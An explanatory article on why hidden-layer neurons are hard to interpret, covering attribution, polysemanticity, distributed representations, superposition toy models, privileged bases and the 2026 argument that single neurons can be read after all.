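# Explaining the hidden layers of neural networks when single neurons have no clear meaning

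## What a hidden layer is and why its neurons are harder to explain than pixels

A neural network is a function built from layers of small computing units called neurons. It turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, into another, such as a score for each thing the image could show. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules connecting the two lists by adjusting thousands or billions of internal numbers until the outputs are right on a large set of examples. The people who ran the procedure then have a working program but don't know how it works. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out, and the layers between input and output are the hardest part to explain. According to Bykov's thesis on computer vision, *Explaining Representations In Deep Neural Networks* (2026), it is generally unknown which concepts these layers encode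 and how a network uses them in its decisions.

### From pixels to a score

Introductions to neural networks usually start with one that recognizes handwritten digits. The network in 3Blue1Brown's lesson *But what is a Neural Network?* takes a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels. Its input layer has 784 neurons, one per pixel, each holding a number between 0.0 (black) and 1.0 (white). Its output layer has ten neurons, one per digit. Between them are two hidden layers of 16 neurons each. LibreTexts' *The architecture of neural networks* explains that "hidden" only means that a layer's neurons are neither inputs nor outputs. Anyone who has the network on a computer can print every number in it, including those in the hidden layers.

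The number a neuron outputs on a given input is its activation. A neuron in the first hidden layer computes its activation from the pixel values $x_1, \dots, x_{784}$ as

$$a = \sigma(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_{784} x_{784} + b).$$

Each $w$ is a weight, a number for one connection. The bias $b$ sets how large the weighted sum has to be before the neuron becomes significantly active, and $\sigma$ is a fixed function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. (Newer networks mostly use a simpler function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.) The second hidden layer does the same with the 16 activations of the first, and the output layer with the 16 activations of the second. The network has 12,960 weights and 42 biases, or 13,002 adjustable numbers. The activations of one layer together form a vector.

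In the output layer, each digit's weighted sum, before any squeezing, is called its logit. This is the raw score the network gives that digit. A last step turns the ten logits into probabilities or something like them, and the digit with the highest value is the network's answer. Many methods in later sections are meant to explain a single logit, such as why the score for "7" went up on a particular image.

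Language models contain the same kind of unit. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) defines a neuron in a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, as one unit of the blocks that alternate with the attention layers. At a given position in the text, the neuron takes in the residual stream (the running vector to which every layer adds its output), applies its weights and a curve, and outputs one number. There are far more of these neurons, and the input is text, but the same terms apply.

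### How much a unit matters and what it stands for

The importance of a pixel or neuron is how much it affects the output, and its meaning is what it represents. People often conflate the two because, with pixels, finding the importance also seems to reveal the meaning.

An attribution is a score for how much one input or neuron contributed to an output. For images, a common method estimates how sensitive the network's output is to a small change in each pixel and displays the result as a heat map over the picture. Ablation is a blunter method, in which the researcher replaces an activation with a reference value, runs the network again and records what changed. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, gives zero and the neuron's average over the training data as the two usual reference values. A third option, resampling, uses the neuron's activation on some other input. In an experiment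 on groups of neurons, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons, so any measure of importance depends on the replacement value.

Neither procedure yields a meaning. A heat map over a photograph seems to, but only because the viewer recognises what is in the bright patch. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples of what such maps leave open. In a photograph of a woodpecker, the Northern Flicker, the map highlights the head, in particular a black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether the stripe's colour, its shape or both mattered. In the other example, a network estimates people's ages, and the maps mark the eye region on three faces that the network placed in the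 age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60. A closer analysis tied these predictions to large irises, more visible white of the eye, and heavy wrinkles, respectively. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the more general point that attribution methods indicate which parts of the input matter for a prediction, but not necessarily how the model processes them.

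So the viewer supplies the meaning even at the level of pixels, and can supply the wrong one.

Experiments have also tested whether neurons with a clear meaning matter more to the network. Researchers measure how selective a neuron is, meaning how much more strongly it fires for one class of images than for the rest, then ablate it and see how far accuracy falls. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports little relationship between the two. Most neurons had little impact on accuracy when ablated, and the ones that did matter were about as likely to have ambiguous responses as clear ones. Counting the worst drop for any single class, instead of the overall drop, produced only a weak correlation, with a magnitude of about 0.22. These are old results on image classifiers, and selectivity for a class is a narrow notion of meaning, but they are still a good reason not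 to assume that the neurons that are easiest to label matter most to the network's accuracy.

### One digit classifier, at the input and one layer in

*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) applies the same analysis at two depths of one digit classifier, and the results differ clearly. The method, which a later section explains, returns sets of variables whose joint state contributes most to the output.

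At the input, the variables are pixels. To tell a 7 from a 1, the method selected the pixels in the 7's top bar and those that reflect its width and slant. To tell a 0 from an 8, it selected the bar in the middle. When the task covered all ten digits, it dropped the 7's top bar and selected the pixels around each digit's general boundary instead. Dropping the bar is reasonable because other digits also have one at the top. A reader can see each selection coloured in on a 28-by-28 grid and quickly judge whether it makes sense.

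In the first hidden layer, the variables are neurons instead of pixels. The method still returns sets, but a set is now something like "neurons 12, 40 and 87" (an invented example), which can't be coloured in on an image as pixels can. Reing and colleagues say they can no longer give intuitive insight into what the features correspond to. They instead measure properties that don't require knowing what the neurons mean, such as how large the sets are and how they change with the way the network was trained.

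The same researchers also studied a language model that sorts sentences by emotion. For one sentence, about enjoying horror-film podcasts, ablating neuron 700 in layer 10 changed the emotion the model assigned. This shows that the neuron mattered for that sentence, at least under the replacement they used. But the label "700" is only a position in a list. Renumbering all the neurons in the layer, and moving their weights with them, would leave every output of the model unchanged.

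Pixels are easier to explain than hidden neurons because each pixel has a known place in the picture, fixed before any training. The network itself doesn't use this layout. 3Blue1Brown's follow-up lesson, *Analyzing our neural network*, points out that nothing in the training procedure for such a simple network takes account of which pixels are neighbours. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, the network should learn about as well as before, but the important pixels for a 7 would look like scattered dots until someone undid the shuffle. People can see the bar of the 7 because they know where each pixel belongs, and the neurons in a hidden layer have no such layout.

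There is a partial way around this. A neuron in the first hidden layer has one weight for each pixel, so one can draw its weights as an image and look at what pattern it is tuned to. 3Blue1Brown's first lesson had described the hope that such drawings would show small edges, which the next layer would assemble into loops and long lines, and the output layer into digits. The trained network classified about 96% of new images correctly. Its weight drawings, however, looked almost random, with some loose blobs and hardly any of the expected edges. (It also labelled an image of random noise a 5, with full confidence.)

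This one case is limited evidence because the network is tiny and of an old type. Image networks designed to reuse the same pattern detector across the whole picture do better. Barez and colleagues recount that Zeiler and Fergus found edge detectors in the early layers of one such network in 2014. But drawing a neuron's weights as a picture soon stops helping in any case. A neuron in the second hidden layer of the small classifier has 16 weights, one for each of 16 neurons whose meanings nobody has identified.

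### Two places to borrow a meaning from

That leaves two ways to explain a neuron: by the inputs that make it fire and by the effect of its output on the network's answer. Barez and colleagues use both in their example of an easily explained neuron. Its activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and raising or lowering it shifts the model's output towards or away from things related to blue. Together, these two observations make it fair to call it a neuron for blue.

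What activates a unit does not always match its effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit in a language model that fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it moves the model's output towards the concept of war. Someone who looked at only one of these would label the unit either "business competition" or "war". Given both, the unit more likely represents war as a figure of speech, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

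Even the upstream half, finding which inputs a neuron responds to, takes more care than it seems to. To find which neurons of a code-writing model respond to Python's `for` loop, Wilam averages each neuron's activation over many generated programs that contain such a loop, then subtracts its average over programs where the word "for" appears in another role, such as in a comment. Without the subtraction, a neuron that merely detects the word would look like one that detects the loop. The difference must then be divided by the neuron's ordinary variation, because a difference of 0.5 is large for a neuron whose activation varies by tenths but negligible for one whose activation varies by tens. The result still depends on which programs were chosen, so "this neuron fires on loops" is a claim about both the neuron and those programs.

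### Meanings that no single neuron has

Single neurons may not be the right units to explain. Some are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. A feature of the input may also show up only in the joint state of several neurons, which is called a distributed representation. Reing and colleagues give the example of the eight bits a computer uses to store a letter.

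In the common ASCII code, a lowercase "i" is 01101001. Suppose the eight bits were eight neurons, and a researcher who did not know the code tried to explain them one at a time. The last bit is on for every second letter of the alphabet, starting with "a". Those letters happen to include all five vowels, so the researcher might mistake the bit for a vowel detector before checking the consonants. Ablation would not help much. Switching off the last bit turns "i" into "h", and switching off the fourth from the right turns it into "a". This shows that the bits matter, but no single bit means "i", because only the whole pattern represents the letter.

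Among letters, the third of the eight bits from the left does have a meaning of its own, because it separates lowercase from capitals. A code can therefore spread one kind of information across many units and still hold another kind in units that can be read individually.

Four output neurons are enough to write any digit in binary, but LibreTexts' *A simple network to classify handwritten digits* reports that a network with ten outputs, one per digit, learns the task better. Its heuristic explanation is that hidden neurons might detect pieces of a digit's shape, which are hard to relate to the first binary bit. That bit is on only for 8 and 9, which share an upper loop, so the last bit is a clearer example. It separates odd digits from even ones, and no stroke is common to 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and missing from the rest. The designer chooses what the output neurons represent, but training determines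 what the hidden neurons represent, and the result may resemble strokes, a binary code, or a mixture.

A researcher who does not know how a layer encodes features has to consider that any group of its neurons might represent a feature together. A layer of $n$ neurons has $2^n$ subsets. For the 16 neurons of the small digit classifier, that makes 65,536, which a computer can check one by one. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about $10^{301}$, too many for any computer to check. Even this count is too low, because activations are continuous and one group of neurons could encode different features in different ranges of their values, as Reing and colleagues note. The 784 pixels also have about $10^{236}$ subsets, but people don't need to search them because they automatically see groups of pixels as bars and loops.

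Researchers have tried to get around the search by choosing in advance what kind of unit to look for. The oldest choice is the single neuron, and since late 2026 researchers have again disputed whether it was ever as hard to interpret as most of the field came to believe. Another choice is a set of neurons, which researchers can score with Fourier coefficients (a measure of how closely the output follows the product of the neurons' on-off states) or by removing the whole set and measuring how the output changes. In networks that deal with cyclic quantities, the unit can be a frequency that many neurons share. The unit can also be a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, can learn a large collection of directions from recorded activations. Several directions together span a subspace, which a researcher can try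 to match to a variable that the network is supposed to compute. Some methods have a language model describe the activations in words instead of searching for a geometric unit.

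## Three reasons a single neuron may have no clear meaning

Labeling the neurons of a hidden layer one at a time can fail for three reasons. A neuron may be polysemantic, which means that it serves several features. A feature may be distributed over several neurons. The layer may also be in superposition, which means that it represents more features than it has neurons. Polysemanticity is a property of a neuron, distribution is a property of a feature, and superposition is a property of a whole layer, but people in the field often confuse them. The post *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* was written because its author kept meeting researchers and grantmakers who treated polysemanticity and superposition as the same thing.

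All three definitions depend on the word "feature", which nobody has defined very well. Roughly, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered counting any function of the input as a feature, or any property that people can understand. They settled loosely on a property for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron, and they admit this is slightly circular.

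Papers also differ in how they use "polysemantic" and "superposition". *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) counts a neuron as polysemantic only if its features are unrelated, so a neuron that fires for terriers and spaniels doesn't qualify, because both are dogs. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, uses "superposition" whenever distributed features share neurons, even if the layer has more neurons than features. The survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, also requires that a single decoding procedure be able to recover every feature to some chosen accuracy. This condition is useful because a plane can contain a thousand different directions, but that doesn't mean two neurons can store a thousand usable features.

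### Cases without superposition

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses an example that Thorpe published in 1989. Suppose a layer of on-off neurons has to represent coloured shapes, with four colours and four shapes. If it has one neuron per colour and one per shape, it has eight neurons for eight features, and a red circle switches on the "red" neuron and the "circle" neuron. Two neurons together represent the red circle, but each still has one clear meaning. Even "red" could be spread across two neurons, and their meaning would stay clear if they represented nothing else.

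Four neurons are also enough if the network gives each of the sixteen combinations of colour and shape its own four-digit binary code, in no particular order. Each neuron is then on for eight combinations and represents neither a colour nor a shape. This is superposition, with sixteen features in four neurons, but the layer can represent only one coloured shape at a time.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two neurons, A and B, each represent one feature, rotating the code by 45 degrees makes feature 1 produce the activations (0.71, 0.71) and feature 2 produce (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the two directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Adding 0.71 times A to 0.71 times B gives 1 when feature 1 is active and 0 when only feature 2 is. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating the code back restores the original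 with no information lost.

A mixture can also be part of the computation. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes a four-neuron network that learned to multiply two numbers approximately. Such a network can use the identity

$$xy = \tfrac14\left[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\right],$$

with neurons that respond to the sum and the difference. A researcher who varied $x$ alone and then $y$ alone would see each neuron respond to both and might conclude that the layer was short of space. It has four neurons for a two-dimensional problem. One could equally say that the sum and the difference are the natural features here, in which case the neurons aren't polysemantic at all. Bleher makes the same point about a neuron that computes the positive part of $x+y$: it is polysemantic if the features are the signs of $x$ and $y$, and has a single meaning if one rotates the input axes. "Any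 assignment of semantics is necessarily ours."

Training can also mix features in one neuron for more ordinary reasons. Two features that usually occur together may end up in the same neuron because separating them helps the network little. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which the random starting weights were enough to make neurons polysemantic, even though the network had room for every feature. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* also attributes some polysemanticity to how language models split words into pieces, because the same piece appears in unrelated words.

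A layer in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so at least one neuron must be polysemantic, meaning it helps represent more than one feature. Polysemantic neurons can also occur without superposition, so finding them is only weak evidence of it.

### Three features in two neurons

Superposition sounds impossible at first, since two numbers can't in general determine three. It works because most combinations of features hardly ever occur. Give each of three features a direction in the plane of two neurons, 120 degrees apart:

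$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

The features have values $f_1, f_2, f_3$, which are never negative. The layer adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value. To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activations by the two numbers of that feature's direction and adds the results. For feature 1 this comes to

$$r_1 = f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2 - \tfrac12 f_3,$$

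and the other two follow the same pattern. A rectifier, which is another name for the ReLU function, then cleans up the reading.

| Active features, each at 1 | Neuron A | Neuron B | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

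When only feature 2 is active, the reading of feature 1 is −0.5, which the rectifier sets to 0. Every input with a single active feature is recovered exactly. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each lowers the other's reading, so both come out at 0.5 instead of 1. A neuron in the next layer that reads only feature 1 then receives the same input as it would if feature 1 were active alone at half strength. When all three features are equally active, the activations cancel, and no decoder could distinguish the result from an empty input.

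This matters more when features are often active together. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active on a fraction $p$ of inputs, independently of the others. If $p$ is 0.01, about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have two or more. If $p$ is 0.5, 57% do, so the code fails on more than half of them.

The alternative is to give two features a neuron each and drop the third. Shi and colleagues compare the two strategies for two features in a single neuron, where sharing has an expected squared error of $2p^2$ and dropping a feature has an error of $p$. For the triangle, sharing has an error of $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$, and dropping a feature again has an error of $p$. At $p = 0.01$ the error from sharing is about 66 times smaller, and it stays smaller until $p$ reaches roughly 0.46. Without the rectifier, a single active feature would produce false readings of −0.5 for the other two.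 For rare features, the error from sharing would then be about $1.5p$, worse than dropping the third feature.

Networks can learn such arrangements in training, at least on problems designed for the purpose. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two hidden units and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Other runs produced triangles like the one above. A purely linear version never stored more features than it had hidden units.

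Larger layers can hold far more directions with little overlap. For $d$ directions of length 1 in a layer of $m$ neurons, the largest overlap between any two is at least $\sqrt{(d-m)/(m(d-1))}$. For three directions in two neurons this bound is 0.5, which the triangle achieves. For 10,000 directions in 1,000 neurons it is only 0.03. Many features of real data also seem to be rare, since most patches of an image contain no dog's head. This makes superposition plausible in real networks, but the toy experiments don't establish it. Elhage and colleagues built the sparse features into their data, and they suspect that some of the tidy geometry is specific to the toy model.

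### Why the neuron basis is special at all

In the triangle example, neuron A sometimes outputs −0.5, which a neuron with its own rectifier couldn't do. The two hidden units only add up their inputs, and the rectifier comes later, at the reading. This makes the units poor candidates for explanation, because rotating all three directions and the reading directions together by 20 degrees changes both units' outputs but leaves every reading in the table the same.

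This is true of any purely linear layer. Suppose a layer computes $Wx$ and the next one multiplies the result by $V$. For any rotation $O$, one can replace $W$ by $OW$ and $V$ by $VO^{\top}$, and

$$VO^{\top}(OWx) = VWx,$$

because $O^{\top}O$ leaves every vector unchanged. The network's outputs are the same, while the individual coordinates of the layer are completely different. There is no reason to expect one of these coordinates to mean anything, and no reason to be disappointed when it doesn't.

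A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately removes most of this freedom. Suppose two neurons are about to output (1, −1). The rectifier turns this into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the rectifier leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The order of the two operations matters, so the next layer can't simply undo the rotation. Renumbering the neurons is still harmless because the rectifier applies the same function to each one, but mixing their values generally changes the result.

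Elhage and colleagues call the axes of such a layer a privileged basis, and they mostly reserve the word "neuron" for those axes. The units inside a transformer's feed-forward blocks have a privileged basis, but word embeddings (the vectors that represent words) and the residual stream don't. Coordinate 12 of the residual stream is therefore no more likely to have a clear meaning than any other direction in it.

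A privileged basis gives features a reason to line up with neurons, because the rectifier can then filter each one separately. It doesn't force them to. Elhage and colleagues tested this with ten features and five neurons, this time with a rectifier on the hidden layer. They trained 1,000 networks in each setting and kept the best. When each feature was active on at least half of the inputs, every neuron served one feature. When features were active on 20 to 50% of inputs, the three most important features kept their own neurons and the next three shared the other two. At 5 to 8%, eight features were spread over all five neurons and none had a neuron to itself. One layer can therefore contain both readable and polysemantic neurons, and a verdict on "neurons" in general may be too coarse. (The toy has an awkward flaw here, in that the network gains nothing from the hidden rectifier and avoids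 its effect whenever it can.)

### The older evidence against neurons

Doubts about neurons began with image classifiers, before this theory was worked out. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) labelled neurons in the usual way, by collecting the images that activate each one most and looking for what they share. They then did the same for random directions, which combine the neurons with arbitrary weights. In a digit classifier, the images that most activated one neuron shared a round lower stroke, and the images for a random direction shared strokes just as visibly. They found the same in AlexNet, a much larger network for photographs. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and that the neurons are no better than a random set of axes.

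That conclusion was too strong for the evidence, which consisted of rows of pictures judged by eye. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a later finding that single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) scored neurons and directions by how similar the five images that most activated each one were. In an early layer of an image classifier, directions found by clustering the activations scored higher than the layer's 256 neurons. Their similarity measure agreed only moderately with human judgements, but together these results suggest that well-chosen directions have the clearest meaning, followed by neurons and then random directions.

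The most famous polysemantic neuron, also in an image classifier, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. To check whether it detected something the two share, such as sleekness, researchers generated many images that strongly activated it. A sleekness detector should have produced some snakes or ferrets, but the researchers got only cats and cars. Others have since reinterpreted this neuron, as the next section describes. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) shows an earlier example, a neuron whose generated image was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub regardless of the image generator's starting point.

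A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on the dataset used to study it. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT could suggest one meaning in one dataset and a different meaning in another. This problem is probably not limited to neurons. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned feature, rather than a neuron, that is associated with green courts and line markings at low activations and with a tennis ball at high ones. Anyone who looked only at the strongest examples would miss the connection to courts. Some of the older evidence that neurons lack clear meanings may instead be evidence against labelling any unit by its top few examples.

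The results looked worse for language models. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* notes that GPT-4 wrote short explanations for 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, but only 5,203 of the explanations (under 2%) captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation. This low score depends on both the neurons and GPT-4's ability to explain them, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* took the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that were most active for each class of a dataset and compared the sets. The sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, while two random sets of that size would overlap by about 30%. This is weak evidence of polysemanticity, because a neuron that responds to writing about films would belong in both sets even though it has a single clear meaning.

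### Two measurements from 2026

Zhou and colleagues ran a small pilot on DINOv3, a recent vision model. They sampled 100 neurons at random, along with 100 features that a variant of the sparse autoencoder had learned. For each neuron or feature, an image generator produced four pictures that strongly activated it. GPT-5.4 then named what the four pictures had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The pass mark was 2.5, so passing required a 3 or a 4.

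| | Mean rating | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
| Learned features | 2.90 | 74% |

The gap is large enough that only a lot of noise could remove it, but the exact percentages are less reliable. In the main experiment, four people rated pictures of 100 learned features made by the same generator, and their average ratings ranged from 2.31 to 3.57, so a different judge could have produced quite different pass rates. Zhou and colleagues also designed the generator with learned features in mind. A neuron can also fail because its pictures are unclear, rather than because it has several clear meanings. The pilot didn't include random directions, so we can't tell whether 28% is higher than the pass rate they would get. It does show that, by this test, a fair minority of neurons are readable on their own.

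Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, found a similar result in a very different model, TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. They gave it hospital records and found that most units were not tied to a single diagnostic code. The most selective pairing they singled out, between a unit in the last layer and the code for congenital malformations, scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 means the unit is tied to only one concept. But these units are coordinates of each layer's output vector. If that vector works like the residual stream of a language model, it has no privileged basis, and even moderately selective coordinates are slightly more selective than one would expect.

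### From "many responses" to "the wrong unit"

Much of the field moved from neurons to other units on the strength of an argument that people seldom write out in full. It goes something like this:

1. Many neurons respond strongly to several things that people regard as unrelated. (Observation, although "unrelated" is a human judgement.)
2. Those things are separate features for the network too. (Assumption.)
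3. The network makes use of each of these responses. (Assumption, which ablation can test neuron by neuron.)
4. A unit that serves several features is no good for explaining the network. (Assumption.)
5. Some other kind of unit has clearer meanings. (Observation in a few networks and on particular tests, assumption elsewhere.)
6. Therefore neurons are the wrong unit.

Superposition, which isn't on the list, is a hypothesis about why premise 1 is true. The conclusion could be right without it, but whether it is true affects what researchers should do next. If a layer of 10,000 neurons represents only ten features, a suitable rotation would give each feature its own axis, and researchers could go on studying the layer one coordinate at a time. If the layer represents a million features, no rotation can do that. Researchers then have to look for many more directions than there are neurons, and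 methods that work for ten features may be useless.

Premise 4 is stronger than it looks. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is ambiguous in isolation, but when the input is a photograph of a street, there may be little doubt about which one it is responding to. That may be enough to explain one output, but not to describe what the neuron does on every possible input.

Premise 2 is the weakest. It is false in the multiplication network, where the neurons that seem to mix $x$ and $y$ respond to a sum and a difference that the computation needs. Checking it in a real network requires finding out what, if anything, a neuron's various triggers have in common for the layers that use its output. The pictures and sentences that activate the neuron are not enough on their own to determine this.

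## The case that single neurons can be read after all

In October and November 2026, researchers at two companies argued that the field had given up too early on reading single neurons. The first was Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire, who co-wrote *Zoom In* (2020), the source of some of the best-known evidence against interpreting neurons individually. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that he and others misread that evidence, and that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first training a second network to untangle them. The essay is informal, and Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, but it still attracted attention. One researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

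Goodfire followed in November with a technical paper on one language model. Two weeks later, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap published two posts from Anthropic's fellows programme about what neurons add to a model's output. These publications challenge different steps of the argument against reading single neurons, so if one is wrong, the others could still be right.

### The cat and car neuron again

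The neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that both have, whereas the usual argument treats cats and cars as two separate features. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, reports that a fox's pointed face, flames and the V-shaped jet of a fireboat also excite the neuron, while round things such as balls and wheels lower its activation.

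This has to be reconciled with the older test, in which researchers generated images that strongly activated the neuron and got only cats and cars. According to Leiphone, Cammarata blames the image generator, which adjusts pixels in whatever way raises the activation. The network's training data contain many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur appear in the generated images even if the outline alone would activate the neuron. Cammarata's team kept the generator closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and looked at what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it.

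Looking at both ends is an improvement, because a label now has to fit two sets of images. But someone still chose the label "V shape" after looking at pictures, as with "cats and cars". Roofs, shirt collars and open books also contain Vs. If the neuron doesn't respond to them, the label is too broad. If it responds to a plain drawn V about as strongly as to a cat, the label is probably right.

Cammarata withdraws a second famous example. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in a spare direction that later neurons could read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. In Leiphone's version, the "dog" neurons respond to anything symmetrical that faces the camera, and later layers pass the signal on to both the car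 and the dog classes.

This was the only circuit of its kind that Cammarata ever saw, and he knows of no other in print. The case for superposition in real image networks is therefore weaker than many people assumed. But the lack of other examples is little evidence that superposition is absent, because tracing a circuit takes a lot of work and nobody knows how many such circuits a thorough search would find.

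### Architecture, tools and the 99% figure

Researchers could interpret almost none of the last layer of InceptionV1, which was a bigger problem than any single neuron. The superposition explanation is that the network has too few neurons. Cammarata instead blames flaws in the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made those layers look even harder to interpret than they were.

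To support this, he reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easily interpretable once the network got the ordinary improvements that engineers have since devised to help deep layers learn. The network's size and training data did not change. This is probably the essay's best argument. The network still had too few neurons, so if that shortage had made them hard to interpret, they should have stayed that way.

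The figure is a share of the neurons in one layer of an improved image classifier. It doesn't cover language models or measure how much of the network's behaviour can be explained. Leiphone's headline, "99% of neurons clearly visible", leaves out these limits. The last layer is also a favourable place to look for readable neurons. In the original InceptionV1, it has 1,024 neurons for about a thousand image classes, or roughly one per class.

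Cammarata partly answers that last worry. He trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. Smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. He didn't find small networks using one neuron for both cars and something unrelated.

Leiphone describes a harsher test, in which Cammarata cut an earlier layer, 3b, from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable, but they were broader than the original ones. One responded to curves and rings, replacing about ten of the old detectors for curves at particular angles, and two responded to circles.

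This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features shared neurons only when each was rare. Curves and circles appear in most photographs, so Cammarata's result is arguably close to what the theory predicts. Shrinking a layer whose features are rare would be a better test, and the small versions of the improved network come closer to doing that.

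*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* provides direct evidence against relying on single neurons. It compares AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, which are the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The neurons reflected what the network does less well and were harder for people to understand. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this result is compatible with Cammarata's view that the old architectures were at fault, but it shows that neurons can be a poor choice in at least some trained networks.

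### Neurons that grow like branches

Cammarata calls most of the remaining polysemanticity recursive generalization. During training, a neuron first responds to one thing, then also to a related thing, then to something related to that. His example from a language model is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who looked at the neuron only after training might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

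Leiphone gives a longer chain from an image network. A neuron for rapeseed flowers also responds to yellow things in general, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and eventually broccoli.

Under superposition, the features that share a neuron are close to arbitrary because they only need to interfere rarely, whereas under recursive generalization each feature has a traceable connection to another. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find. He saw them expand to related features rather than unrelated ones.

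However, a patient person can connect almost any two things in four or five steps. If rapeseed to broccoli counts as coherent, it is hard to say what would count as arbitrary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of interpretability methods that produced plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Tracking a neuron as it develops is better than inventing a story afterwards, because each step can be dated to a point in the training run. It would still help to know how often people find an equally convincing chain between triggers taken from two different neurons.

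Even if a neuron's history is coherent, someone who sees the trained neuron fire still has to work out whether a flower or a vegetable caused it.

### Gated neurons and their two ends

An older OpenAI project, started by Cammarata, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the language model GPT-2. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

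A pole is one end of a neuron's range, positive or negative. It matters here because the neurons of most current language models have a more complicated structure than those described so far. They are SwiGLU neurons, or gated neurons, and each one computes two weighted sums of the residual stream $x$ instead of one:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

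SiLU is a smooth version of the rectifier. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, turns large negative ones into almost 0 and never goes below about −0.28. So the first sum acts as a gate that determines whether the neuron responds, while the second sets the sign and much of the size of the response.

| Gate sum | Up sum | SiLU of the gate sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.93 | 7.86 |
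| 4 | −2 | 3.93 | −7.86 |
| −4 | 2 | −0.07 | −0.14 |
| −4 | −2 | −0.07 | 0.14 |

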